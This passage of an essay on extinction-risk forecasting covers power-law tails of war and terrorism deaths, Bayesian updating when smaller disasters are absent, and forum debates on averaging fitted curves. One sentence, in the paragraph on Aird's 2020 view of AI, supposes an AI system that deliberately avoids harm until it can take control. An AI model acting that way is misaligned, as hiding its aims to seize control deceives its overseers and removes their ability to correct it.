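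Hanson's two estimates for extinction by war rest on different assumptions about this. Let T be the number of people alive and S the strength of a disaster, measured by the deaths the power law would give if the population were unlimited. If everyone is equally vulnerable, the number of deaths D is the smaller of S and T. (The paper prints "max" in this formula, but only "min" makes sense.) A disaster with S equal to T kills everyone, while one with S at 90% of T leaves a tenth of humanity alive.

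If people differ widely in their resistance, Hanson instead uses

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

A disaster with S equal to T now kills only half of humanity. Killing 90% requires a disaster nine times as strong, and each further tenfold reduction in survivors requires a disaster about ten times as strong as the one before.

Whether resistance is equal or unequal greatly affects how common smaller versions are. With Hanson's exponent of 0.41 for wars and equal resistance, there are about 2.6 events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, including extinctions, for each one that kills everyone. With unequal resistance, there are about 4,000 such events for each one that leaves fewer than a hundred people alive. Hanson based this minimum on the groups of about seventy people who seem to have colonised Polynesia and the New World, but he warns that many thousands of survivors might be needed if they were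 scattered and could not reach each other. If humanity needed 10,000 survivors, the ratio would fall to about 650.

The evidence for the second formula is thin. Hanson mentions that survival follows a similar pattern in some biological cases, citing bacteria and spores under extreme shock pressure. He presents both formulas as guesses about a range with no data. People differ in their distance from others, their stores of food and their health, but how much this helps depends on the danger. Living on an isolated island, for example, would help in an epidemic but not in a physics accident that destroyed the planet.

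### Layers of defence

Differences between people matter at the end of a catastrophe, when most of humanity is already dead, but a danger can also stop much earlier. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The probability of extinction is

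p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention, g the probability that the resulting catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

The formula is used to decide where to spend money, but it also gives the number of smaller versions to expect. If a share e of global catastrophes end in extinction, humanity survives 1/e − 1 global catastrophes for each extinction. That is nine if e is 10% and one if e is 50%. The expression has the same form as the asteroid formula, with 1/e in place of (D2/D1)^a. There are also catastrophes that never become global. If g and e are both 10%, there are 90 of these for each extinction.

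A danger therefore has few smaller versions if both g and e are close to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that g is close to 1 for a large asteroid, because its effects would be global before anyone could respond. But e could still be small, since people might survive on stored food or find other ways to feed themselves. Large asteroids could then cause no local disasters but many global ones that humanity survives.

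Their account of how damage grows helps to estimate g. An epidemic grows through many moderate steps, and each step gives people another chance to respond. A nuclear war can grow from a few people's decisions to a global disaster in very few steps, which leaves fewer chances to stop it. The estimate of e depends on how the danger would reach the last survivors. A burst of gamma rays might reach the entire planet at once. A pathogen has to travel with people, so it could miss isolated groups. An actor who wanted to kill everyone could look for the survivors and anticipate their plans, which is why the intentions of whoever makes a pathogen matter so much.

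The three stages are not independent, so a forecaster should not estimate e from how well people cope in normal times. A catastrophe can damage the institutions that would have limited the next stage, and a second disaster soon after the first might kill a population that could have survived either one alone. In Hanson's illustrative war scenario, only one in fifty survivors of the initial destruction also survives the social collapse that follows.

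## What the absence of smaller versions shows about a new danger

Ngo replied to Tobias that it was too early to expect small engineered pandemics. Aird agreed and extended the point to most of Ord's "unforeseen" and "other" dangers, which he thought Ord expected to come mainly from future technologies. He borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of each new invention as a ball drawn from an urn. A technology that has not been invented is a ball still in the urn, so it cannot have caused a small disaster. The commenter who had argued for threshold mechanisms came to see this as the main problem with Tobias's argument.

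Both replies concern exposure, which is the time during which a danger has been possible and so could have produced smaller versions.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Suppose that a danger causes extinction at a rate r, that events of at least some smaller size are k times as frequent, and that the exposure is T. The expected number of these events is krT. If they strike independently, the chance of seeing none is

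P(none) = e^(−krT)

Tobias's 3% per century makes r about 0.03. The table assumes a tail exponent of 1.0.

| Smallest event counted | k | Chance of none in 100 years | Chance of none in 10 years | Chance of none with no exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity | 10 | 74% | 97% | 100% |
| 1% of humanity | 100 | 5% | 74% | 100% |
| 0.1% of humanity (about 8 million people) | 1,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% | 100% |

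The strength of Tobias's argument therefore depends on how small an event one counts. The absence of 10% events is still weak evidence, but a century without a 0.1% event is almost impossible on these assumptions. With an exponent of 0.6, events of at least 0.1% are only about 63 times as frequent as extinction, and a century without one has a 15% chance. If there was no exposure, no events would occur whatever the rate, so their absence cannot favour one rate over another.

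Statisticians also use the formula in reverse. Since e^(−3) is about 5%, someone who has seen no events during an exposure E can reject rates above 3/E with 95% confidence. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) applies this to computers in space. An operator needs about 300 node-years without a catastrophic failure to show that fewer than one node in a hundred fails that way each year. For a danger with smaller versions, the exposure E is k times T. Rejecting an extinction rate of 3% per century takes 1,000 years without a 10% event, 100 years without a 1% event, or ten years without a 0.1% event.

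An absence of events is easy to misread even when the true rate is known. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) set a software tool to fail at random at three rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Ninety batches of up to 50 trials produced no failures. At those rates, about 88 of the 90 batches would be expected to have none. The simplest estimate of the failure rate, failures divided by trials, would have been zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Quigley and Revie's warning that such an estimate is inadequate for anyone who wants to avoid risk.

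### The cost of counting smaller events

Counting smaller events strengthens the test but adds assumptions. The last row of the table is valid only if one power law holds for death tolls from 0.1% to 100% of humanity, and if the small events come from a mechanism that could kill everyone.

The thread shows how easy it is to overlook this second condition. The commenter argued that Tobias's reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion. If each smaller size of catastrophe is much more frequent than the next, and no unknown danger has killed even 0.1% of people, then extinction from unknown causes must be almost impossible. Tobias replied that many things have killed on that scale. By Tobias's figures, smoking kills more than one person in a thousand every year, bad diets and inactivity each do the same, and cars killed about 60 million people in the twentieth century, which nobody in 1900 would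 have known to expect. But no version of road accidents kills everyone. These deaths show that new technologies can do great harm, but they are little evidence of how often a mechanism that could cause extinction stops before it kills everyone.

Somebody must also recognise the event for what it is. A small outbreak of an engineered pathogen might pass for a natural one. If people would recognise only one in ten such outbreaks, the k of 1,000 in the table is in effect 100, and the chance of a century with no recognised outbreak rises from almost nothing to 5%.

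### Dangers that grow

The formula assumes a constant rate, which poorly describes a technology that is still spreading. *Exaggerating the risks* quotes an interview in which Ord says that the spread of biotechnology makes the pool of people with access to it thousands or millions of times larger, and so more likely to include someone who wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

Suppose the danger is proportional to the number of people with access, which has been doubling every five years. That number keeps doubling for another 50 years, until it is about a thousand times larger, and then stays level. Suppose also that the total chance of extinction over the next century is 3%. All past exposure then adds up to about seven years at today's level of danger, while exposure over the next century adds up to nearly 59,000 years at that level.

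Even if smaller versions are 1,000 times as frequent as extinction, the expected number so far is only about 0.004, and the chance of having seen none is 99.6%. After another 50 years, the expected number would be nearly four, and the chance of having seen none would be about 2%. So Ngo can accept that smaller versions are common and still expect none yet, but on these assumptions he could not keep expecting none indefinitely.

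In the example, small and total events become possible at the same time. In practice, a cruder technology may be enough to cause the small ones, as with the atomic bombs of 1945, so the risk of them can begin earlier. Aird could therefore accept Ngo's reply and still expect smaller versions to come first once a new danger has arrived.

### How far silence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule combines the chance of seeing no smaller events with what the forecaster believed beforehand. According to *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023), the result is highly sensitive to this prior when nobody has observed any events.

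Two forecasters might both expect an average of 0.03 extinctions per century from some danger. One is certain of that rate, while the other thinks there is a 90% chance that the danger is not real and a 10% chance that the rate is 0.3. Both believe that 10% events are ten times as frequent as extinction, and they then live through a century of exposure without a 10% event. The first forecaster was already certain of the rate, so stays at 0.03. The second would have expected three 10% events if the danger were real, with only a 5% chance of none. The second forecaster's probability that the danger is real therefore falls from 10% to about 0.6%, and the expected rate of extinction falls to less than 0.002 per century.

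Most people's uncertainty is somewhere in between. A common choice of prior for an unknown rate is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/b. After an exposure E with no events, the mean becomes

a/(b + E)

where E is again k times T. If a is 1 and the mean is 3% per century, b is about 33 centuries. A century without a 10% event lowers the mean to 2.3%, and a century without a 1% event lowers it to 0.75%. Someone who trusts Ord's figures to within a factor of three should move less than Aird, who thought that they might be wrong by orders of magnitude.

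Engineers face a similar problem with machines that must never fail badly. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety-critical software for working out what one can rigorously claim after seeing only failure-free runs. The method needs only a partial prior, such as 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 1 in 1,000. The paper also points out that engineers usually redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, which makes the old data obsolete. In the same way, if a small engineered pandemic led governments to restrict the technology, the earlier rate of such pandemics would no longer apply.

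When there has been no exposure, none of these methods changes the estimate. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics then depends entirely on the arguments for it, which *Exaggerating the risks* considers insufficient. Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from natural causes could be, but not the risk from future technologies. People could have made a similar argument whenever the world was changing, however, and Aird conceded that a lack of experience does not by itself justify great concern. He thought that one also needs specific reasons to believe that a coming technology is dangerous.

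### Dangers that nobody has noticed

The commenter expected most still-unknown dangers to have threshold mechanisms, because small disasters would have revealed the others. Aird thought the absence of small disasters also made it less likely that unknown dangers exist.

One calculation shows both effects. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an undiscovered danger exists which would cause extinction at a rate of 3% per century. If it exists, it is equally likely to have a continuum mechanism or a threshold mechanism. Under the continuum mechanism, events that kill at least 1% of humanity are 100 times as frequent as extinction. Under the threshold mechanism, there are no smaller versions. The table shows the probabilities before and after a century in which nothing happens.

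| Hypothesis | Before | After a silent century of exposure | If the danger is not yet possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such danger | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| Danger with a continuum mechanism | 25% | 2% | 25% |
| Danger with a threshold mechanism | 25% | 32% | 25% |

The commenter is right that threshold mechanisms come to dominate, since they now make up 95% of the probability that a danger exists. Aird is also right that this probability falls, from 50% to 34%, and the expected rate of extinction falls with it, from 1.5% to about 1% per century. Searching longer for smaller events cannot lower that rate much further, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from threshold mechanisms, which would not produce such events.

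The last column covers the dangers that worried Aird most, those from technologies or actions that are still to come. The absence of smaller versions doesn't make these dangers less likely or change their probable mechanism. A forecaster who uses the commenter's argument to conclude that they will probably strike without warning is relying on a selection effect that can't have operated yet.

### The objection from 1917 and 1944

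The commenter had picked 1917 and 1944 because they came just before the great influenza and the atomic bomb. Aird replied with the example of a disaster that strikes once in 200 years. If one forecaster gives it a 0.5% chance every year and another gives it 5%, the second looks ten times better in the year it happens, but would have expected ten such disasters over the 200 years. The full record of one disaster and 199 quiet years is about 1,000 times as probable under the first forecast. Neither two hand-picked years nor a few quiet decades can therefore show whether a method is well calibrated.

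The commenter then explained that the objection was about discovering new kinds of danger. People had learned of several dangers without common smaller versions, and Tobias's argument seemed to rule out ever learning of another. Before anyone had thought of AI, the argument would have led people to conclude that AI was impossible or that its smaller disasters would be more likely than extinction. Aird thought this objection overstated Tobias's claim, which he read as saying that silence is some evidence against a high estimate, leaving room for surprises.

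The examples were also weak. Natural pandemics have common smaller versions, and the 1918 influenza had a deadlier predecessor in the Black Death. The commenter withdrew both examples and suggested AI, the extreme risks of climate change, physics experiments and self-replicating nanotechnology instead. Aird replied that climate change is already doing damage on a smaller scale. Nobody has clear evidence that the others could jump from little harm to total harm. None of them has caused a global catastrophe, so they aren't examples of the expectation of smaller versions failing, and people disagree about whether it will fail for them.

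Nuclear weapons in 1944 are a better test of Ngo's point than of Tobias's. There had been no exposure to them, so the absence of nuclear explosions was no evidence about how destructive they would be. A forecaster using the formula correctly would not have ruled them out, but would have needed another reason to expect them, such as knowledge of nuclear physics.

### Where one danger ends and another begins

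That last argument treats nuclear weapons as a new danger. Aird pointed out that one could also see them as part of a long trend towards more powerful weapons and more destructive wars. On that view, people have been exposed to the danger for centuries and there have been many smaller versions, so there is no absence to explain. He acknowledged that much of the dispute depends on how people categorise things.

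Engineered pandemics have the same problem. The record of pandemics in general is long and includes many smaller versions, but if engineered pandemics are a separate class, there are no smaller versions and the period of exposure is short. Tobias's argument works best for a class that is narrow enough to have no smaller versions and old enough for their absence to matter. Someone who chooses the class after looking at the record can make that absence seem like strong evidence or irrelevant.

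A new danger has no record from which to estimate k in the formula, so a forecaster has to borrow k from an older class of danger. Taking k from natural pandemics and T from the history of genetic engineering means assuming that engineering changes how often pandemics start but not how their sizes are distributed. This assumption could be wrong in either direction. A designer might aim for the highest possible death toll, which would make smaller versions less common, or might usually fail, which would make smaller versions more common.

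A sensible class therefore groups events by what limits their severity. The first atomic bombs belonged with other weapons because there were so few of them. A large arsenal might not belong there if a war fought with it could cause a nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. The commenter thought that such a winter could perhaps kill everyone, and Aird agreed that this was plausible. So an invention can change class as people build more of it, and its early record becomes a poorer guide to its later risk.

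Aird saw AI in a similar way in 2020. By then it had done very little damage, apart from a handful of deaths involving driverless cars and episodes such as the stock market "flash crash". He took this to be weak evidence, because he thought most researchers would call the risk at that time extremely low and expect it to rise as systems became more capable. Those incidents count as smaller versions of a future catastrophe if it would come from similar errors, but not if it would come from a system that deliberately avoided doing harm until it could take control.

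### Why speculative dangers attract more worry

Ord's highest figures are for dangers with short records or none. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, argues that such a pattern would arise even among people who reason well. When people first hear of some dangers, they can reasonably think each has about a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe by default. If they could then learn the truth about each one, they would have a 90% chance of becoming less worried about it. They can do this for the dangers that are easy to study, so they become less worried about most of those, while their estimates for the others stay near 10%.

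In the discussion below *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, Garfinkel compares this to two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of always paying out and a 90% chance of never paying out. The player cannot see the payouts, but only the first machine has a model number, which the player can use to ask the manufacturer about it. The player will probably soon learn that the first machine never pays out, and will still give the second a 10% chance. It is then rational to prefer the second machine, although nothing about the machine itself makes it more promising.

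Exposure has the same effect as the model number. The second forecaster in the earlier example began with a 10% chance that a danger was real and ended at about 0.6% after a century without an event. If that forecaster had started with the same beliefs about a danger that is not yet possible, the estimate for it would still be 10%, and it would seem about 18 times as likely to be real as the old danger. The gap comes entirely from what people have been able to observe, so it is not evidence that Ord made a mistake or that new dangers are worse by nature.

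The argument does not justify the starting figure of 10%. One reader objected that about 99% of the ideas that provoke an initial "maybe" would turn out not to be serious threats. Even if each of those kept a 1% chance and the remaining ideas were certain to kill everyone, the initial estimate should be

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 2%

Garfinkel replied that he meant only the most plausible candidates, such as overpopulation as many serious people saw it in the 1960s and 1970s. He would start below 1% for something like the collapse of honeybee populations. Another reader thought that 50% might not be unreasonable for a technology more powerful than humans. Their estimates will stay about as far apart as they began, because there is little evidence to bring them closer.

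*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) examines a related problem called the optimizer's curse. When estimates contain random error, the highest ones tend to be too high. Suppose five dangers each have a true probability of 0.1%, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. The top estimate then has a 97% chance of being 1%. People who take the top of such a ranking at face value will overestimate the danger on average, unlike Garfinkel's reasoners, who are right on average about the dangers they cannot study. The curse is worse for dangers without a record, because their estimates can contain larger errors and there are no smaller events to correct them.

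## Extending a fitted curve beyond the worst recorded event

Wars and terrorist attacks have long records, but no recorded event comes close to extinction. Eight billion battle deaths would be about 480 times the Second World War's total. To estimate the chance of a war that large, forecasters fit a curve to the sizes of recorded events and extend it far past the largest one. Several curves usually fit the record about equally well, but the probabilities they give for extinction can differ by many orders of magnitude.

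### How to fit a tail

Small events often follow a different pattern from large ones, so a forecaster chooses a threshold and fits the curve only to events above it. Raising the threshold excludes more of the small events that would distort the curve, but leaves fewer events to fit. *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses an algorithm that picks the threshold at which the fitted curve stays closest to the data.

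The forecaster then needs a formula for the sizes above the threshold. A power law is one choice. The generalised Pareto distribution is more flexible and has the power law as a special case:

P(size ≥ u + y, given that size ≥ u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold, y is the amount by which an event exceeds it, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The sign of ξ determines what happens far beyond the data:

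- If ξ is positive, the tail eventually becomes a power law with a tail exponent of 1/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the formula turns into e^(−y/σ). The tail is then exponential, and very large events are vanishingly rare.
- If ξ is negative, no event can be larger than u + σ/|ξ|.

The table gives an example of each, with both the threshold and σ set to 0.1% of humanity. The probabilities are for events that have passed the threshold.

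| ξ | Kind of tail | Chance of killing at least 0.3% | Chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Power law with exponent 1.0 | 33% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 | Exponential | 14% | about 1 in 10^434 |
| −0.2 | Ends at 0.6% of humanity | 8% | 0 |

With 20 events above the threshold, a forecaster would expect about seven, three or two of them to reach 0.3%, depending on the curve. Chance could easily hide differences that small, and a real fit would also adjust σ to bring each curve closer to the data. But the three curves have very different implications for extinction.

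Extreme value theory supports using the generalised Pareto distribution because, for nearly all standard distributions, the sizes above a threshold approach this form as the threshold rises. But the theorem describes a limit, and Clauset has pointed out that nobody can tell how close a given record is to it. For example, the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, has a ξ of zero in the limit but can look like a power law over several orders of magnitude.

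A careful forecaster therefore also fits alternatives such as the lognormal and tests whether one curve fits the data clearly better than the others. Often none does, and the forecaster has to extrapolate with every curve that the tests haven't ruled out.

### Terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard asked how surprising the attacks of 11 September 2001 were, given the other deadly attacks in their data, which covered 13,274 attacks from 1968 to 2007. They left out the attack on New York, which they counted as 2,749 deaths, and fitted a curve to the rest. The largest remaining attack was a bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, that killed about 500 people, so the curve had to extend to about five and a half times the largest death toll it was fitted to.

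To allow for chance in the record, they drew thousands of artificial records of the same length from the real one, with some attacks appearing several times and others not at all. They refitted the curve to each and averaged the results.

| Curve | Chance that a deadly attack kills at least 2,749 | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 1 in 37,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
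| Power law, threshold chosen afresh each time | 1 in 29,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1 in 64,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Lognormal | 1 in 111,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential also eventually falls faster than a power law. A statistical test could not distinguish these alternatives from the power law, but for an attack of this size the choice of curve makes only a threefold difference. Under all four curves, such an attack was not an outlier.

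The 11–35% range is for the whole world over 40 years, and it depends on treating all attacks as one class. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon and combined them, the estimate rose to 56%.

They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. With 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 2007, the chance of another attack of this size was 19–46%, depending on which curve they used. With 400 attacks a year it was 4–12%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%. So the assumed number of attacks changed the forecast more than the choice of curve did.

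titotal extended a power law for terrorism all the way to extinction and got a chance of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. This goes more than six orders of magnitude past the deadliest attack. titotal put no trust in the result, because a trend can hold over many orders of magnitude and then collapse, and new technology could make large attacks easier or harder.

The exponent alone makes the estimated risk of extinction very uncertain. Clauset and Woodard's tail exponent is 1.4, give or take 0.1. If we extrapolate from attacks that kill at least ten people and assume they continue at their historical frequency, an exponent of 1.4 gives a risk of about 0.4 in a billion over 50 years. An exponent of 1.3 gives titotal's 3 in a billion, and 1.5 gives about 0.05 in a billion. All three estimates assume that the power law holds all the way up to extinction. Between exponents of 1.3 and 1.5,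 the estimated frequency of attacks like 11 September changes by a factor of three, but the risk of extinction changes by a factor of 60.

### The dispute over wars

Stephen Clare, who studies conflict between great powers, put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%. He relied on a power law that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller had fitted to battle deaths. Under that law, a war has a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people in battle. If wars keep breaking out every two years, the chance of one that deadly by 2100 is about 1.2%. Clare's estimate also allowed for the possibility that war has become less frequent since 1945.

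Clare and a colleague, Rani Martin, later reviewed the evidence for the power law. The studies they found gave tail exponents from 0.35 to 0.74 (density exponents from 1.35 to 1.74). With the lowest exponent, one in nine wars as large as the Second World War would reach eight billion deaths, and with the highest, about one in 100 would. Only two of the studies had tried other curves, and in both, other curves also fitted well.

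In December 2023 Vasco Grilo, another writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of the years from 1816 to 2014, measured by war deaths as a share of the world's population. He counted combatant deaths and assumed that equally many civilians died. His power law gave a 0.0122% chance of extinction per year, almost the same as Clare's estimate, which is equivalent to 0.0124% per year. His generalised Pareto distribution gave exactly zero, because its tail ended before extinction. He measured fit by the share of variance explained, which was 99.7% for the power law and 99.8% for the generalised Pareto distribution.

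The published figures cover different periods, so the table converts them to a full century at a constant rate.

| Estimate of extinction by war | As published | Per century |
|---|---|---|
| Clare, power law | just under 1% by 2100 | 1.2% |
| Grilo, power law | 0.0122% per year | 1.2% |
| Grilo, generalised Pareto | 0 | 0 |
| Grilo, median of the 100 best-fitting curves | 6.36 × 10^−14 per year | about 6 in a trillion |
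| Grilo, mean of the same 100 curves | 0.132% per year | 12% |

The median was Grilo's preferred estimate, although he said it could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

The close fits are less impressive than they seem, because the worst tenth of 199 years is only about 20 data points. Grilo compared each curve with a histogram whose number of bars was the square root of the number of data points. That gives four or five bars, which many curves can match. Clauset, who commented on a draft, said of the whole exercise that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science", and warned that this measure of fit is a poor guide to heavy tails.

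Extreme value theory doesn't justify a probability of zero either. As Grilo acknowledged, he fitted the curves to the logarithms of the death rates, but the theorem supports using a generalised Pareto distribution for the death rates themselves. If deaths follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution, which has a ξ of zero. Even a slightly negative ξ would put a maximum on the size of wars, and 20 years of data are hardly enough to distinguish it from zero.

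Clare accepted that his estimate was probably too high and that he should have allowed for other curves, but he thought Grilo had gone much too far in the other direction. He objected, among other things, that consecutive years of the same war are not independent, so whole wars would be a better unit. Grilo replied that the unit made almost no difference for the power law, and that a long war could kill eight billion people without causing extinction if births replaced them.

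Clare also argued that the past is a poor sample of the present. He thought the Second World War was so large partly because of globalisation and new technologies such as machine guns and bombs, and that the distribution had shifted again since. Grilo answered that the share of humanity killed in conflicts shows no clear trend since 1400, and that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962. Neither point removes the problem, because a long-run average mostly describes wars fought without nuclear weapons, and nobody in the nineteenth century had even a small nuclear arsenal.

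Another commenter argued that someone who fitted curves to deaths from asteroid impacts over the past 200 years would conclude that an impact killing a billion people was almost impossible. Grilo replied that reaching extinction would mean extrapolating at least seven orders of magnitude, compared with two and a half for wars, and that the risk of extinction by asteroid is tiny anyway. The second reply doesn't address the commenter's example, which was a billion deaths. If a 3 km asteroid could kill that many people, the astronomical record implies such an impact about once every few million years. That is far more often than a curve fitted to a record with almost no deaths would predict, so evidence about the cause of a catastrophe can be far more informative than past death tolls.

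### Averaging over curves that disagree

The mean estimate from Grilo's 100 best curves is about 20 billion times the median, so most of the dispute is about how to combine the estimates.

Ryan Greenblatt argued for something close to the mean. Suppose a forecaster considers ten models of the tail, gives each a 10% chance of being right, and finds that the data barely favour one over another. The probability of extinction is then

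P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

where each w is the probability that a model is right and each p is the probability of extinction if it is. If one model gives 0.01% and the other nine give essentially zero, the answer is 0.001%. The model with the heaviest tail dominates the result because the others contribute almost nothing. Greenblatt thought this was the correct behaviour, since the possibility of a heavy tail is where the risk comes from. Clare agreed that some kind of mean was better than the median.

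Grilo disliked how much a single curve could matter. The mean estimate from his 33 best-fitting curves was about 10^−13 per year, and adding the 34th raised it by nearly eight orders of magnitude. He conceded that Greenblatt was in a sense right in theory, because only one curve can be correct, but he defended the median on practical grounds. Medians had outperformed means for combining predictions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and a successful forecasting team discards its members' most extreme answers before averaging.

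That evidence is about people who all answer the same question with some error, so an extreme answer is often a mistake. Grilo's curves are rival hypotheses about how wars behave, and an extreme result from one of them is what follows if that hypothesis is true. The formula above is then a rule of probability, and only the weights are open to disagreement.

The rule makes Grilo's preferred figure for the chance of extinction, 6.36 × 10^−14 per year, hard to defend. The power law gives 0.0122%, so the overall chance can be that low only if its weight is at most about one in two billion. Nobody in the exchange claimed to be that sure that the power law fails.

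But equal weights are not reasonable either. Grilo's list was whatever distributions a software library contained, and many of them are closely related. Some of the curves gave annual chances of up to nearly 3%. If that rate had applied since 1816, humanity would have had only a 0.3% chance of reaching 2014, so such curves deserve very little weight. They also make the plain mean ten times higher than the power law's estimate.

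If a forecaster gives the power law a 10% chance of holding all the way to extinction and treats the risk under the other curves as zero, the estimated extinction risk is about 0.12% per century. Clare reached a similar figure from a different argument. Grilo had pointed out that any curve with a risk as high as Clare's estimate implied at least a 14.8% chance that a war killing a tenth of humanity in a year would kill everyone, which Grilo found far too high. Clare said this was "perhaps not ludicrously high" but that his estimate might be ten times too large.

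Clauset and Woodard chose not to average their curves, because an average can hide uncertainty about the tail and appear more precise than it is. This worked because their curves all gave broadly the same answer. For extinction by war, the separate estimates range from zero to several percent a year, and anyone who needs a single number has to choose how to weight them.

### Where a power law might stop

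The same disagreement had come up years earlier between Hanson and the statistician Cosma Shalizi. Shalizi, Clauset and the physicist Mark Newman had tested about two dozen data sets that others had described as power laws. In *Rah Power Laws*, Hanson read the results as resounding support. By his count, only three data sets gave the power law less than moderate support, and even for those no other specific curve was significantly better.

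Shalizi replied in *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012) that the tests had rejected a pure power law outright in seven cases. Only one data set, on how often people use different words, gave it good support against all the rivals. In many of the others, the power law survived only with an exponential cut-off, which multiplies the density by

e^(−x/L)

where L is roughly the size at which the tail starts to fall much faster. Forest fires, solar flares and earthquakes clearly needed a cut-off. War deaths fitted a cut-off or a lognormal slightly better than a pure power law, but the difference was too small to decide the matter. Shalizi's complaint was that Hanson's largest disasters depend entirely on the part of the curve that the cut-off removes.

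Hanson added a note to his post conceding that worst-case fears are weaker if power laws with exponents below 1, such as those for wars, tend to fit better with a cut-off. His reading and Shalizi's are both fair descriptions of tests that mostly failed to show which curve fit better. But those tests covered only the range of the recorded data, and Hanson's argument depends on the curve holding beyond that range.

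The data help little in choosing how to extend the curve. Suppose that battle deaths follow a power law with an exponential cut-off at a scale of 100 million deaths, about six times the battle deaths of the Second World War. The cut-off lowers the density at the size of the Second World War by only 15%, which nobody could detect from a single war of that size. At eight billion deaths, it lowers the density by a factor of more than 10^34.

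People have therefore looked for reasons why wars might stop growing. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky found that the largest international wars fell short of the power law that fitted the rest, though they had only 13 such wars. They suggested that public pressure for peace grows as a war draws in more of the population, and that huge wars become too complicated to manage. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, objected to Clare that a war would be unlikely to continue once 90% of people were dead.

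Clare and Martin were not fully convinced. They thought nineteenth-century weapons probably limited the size of wars, but that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons may have removed that limit. If so, the wars since 1816 come from two distributions, and a forecaster who fits one curve to all of them learns little about the current one. Koehler's objection is also weaker for a pathogen, which could keep spreading after the fighting stopped.

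### A catalogue of catastrophes

Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* pools several kinds of disaster. It lists 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, six cases of slavery or other forced labour, and three natural disasters. Seventeen of these lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. Eleven of the 17 happened after 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year.

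For death rates above 1%, the frequency of these fast catastrophes was roughly inversely proportional to the share killed, a tail exponent of 1.0. Events with a 10% death rate therefore occur about once in 500 years. This pattern is an average over all causes, so it doesn't give the exponent for any single cause. The average would also hide a threshold mechanism that struck only rarely.

At the lower end, the curve predicts too many events. Extending it down to a death rate of 0.1% gives 0.2 events a year, but Steinhardt counted only 0.08. He offers two explanations, which have very different implications for extinction. If historians missed many of the smaller disasters, the curve could still be right, and its upper end would be unaffected. If the true distribution is lognormal, the curve bends throughout, and a straight extension would overestimate how often the largest events happen. Under-reporting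 certainly plays some part, since the number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again later, even for famines.

Steinhardt stopped well short of extinction. Extending the curve by another factor of ten, from 10% to 100% of the population killed, would give an extinction rate of 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000. That is 2% per century, much lower than Ord's total of 1 in 6. But *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. At that rate, the expected number of extinctions over that time would be 40, and the chance of surviving to the present would be e^(−40), or about 4 in a billion billion.

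The extension must be wrong, at least for most of the past. The catalogue covers a time of empires, cities and trade, when armies and diseases could reach much of the world's population. Early humans lived in small, scattered groups, which would have made them harder to wipe out with a war or an epidemic. Hanson's formula for unequal resistance would also be enough by itself to reconcile the extended curve with humanity's survival. In a population of a million that needs 100 survivors, extinction takes a disaster about 10,000 times as strong as it would if everyone were equally vulnerable. With an exponent of 1.0, the expected number of extinctions in 200,000 years falls from 40 to 0.004.

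### What humanity's survival rules out

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this long survival to set an upper limit on the risk. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), the same formula that gives the chance of seeing no smaller versions of a danger. Over 200,000 years, the chance of survival is about one in ten at a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, and about one in a million at a rate of 1 in 14,000. They treat the first rate as a likely upper limit and the second as an almost certain one. If the record starts with the genus *Homo* two million years ago, the likely limit drops to 1 in 870,000 per year.

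Other evidence is consistent with these limits. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a 1.8 in a million chance of going extinct each year, and that a typical human-like species lasted between 600,000 and a million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may occur more often than the limit, once every 17,000 years by one estimate. But people survived the largest eruption of the past two million years, about 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa did well before and after it.

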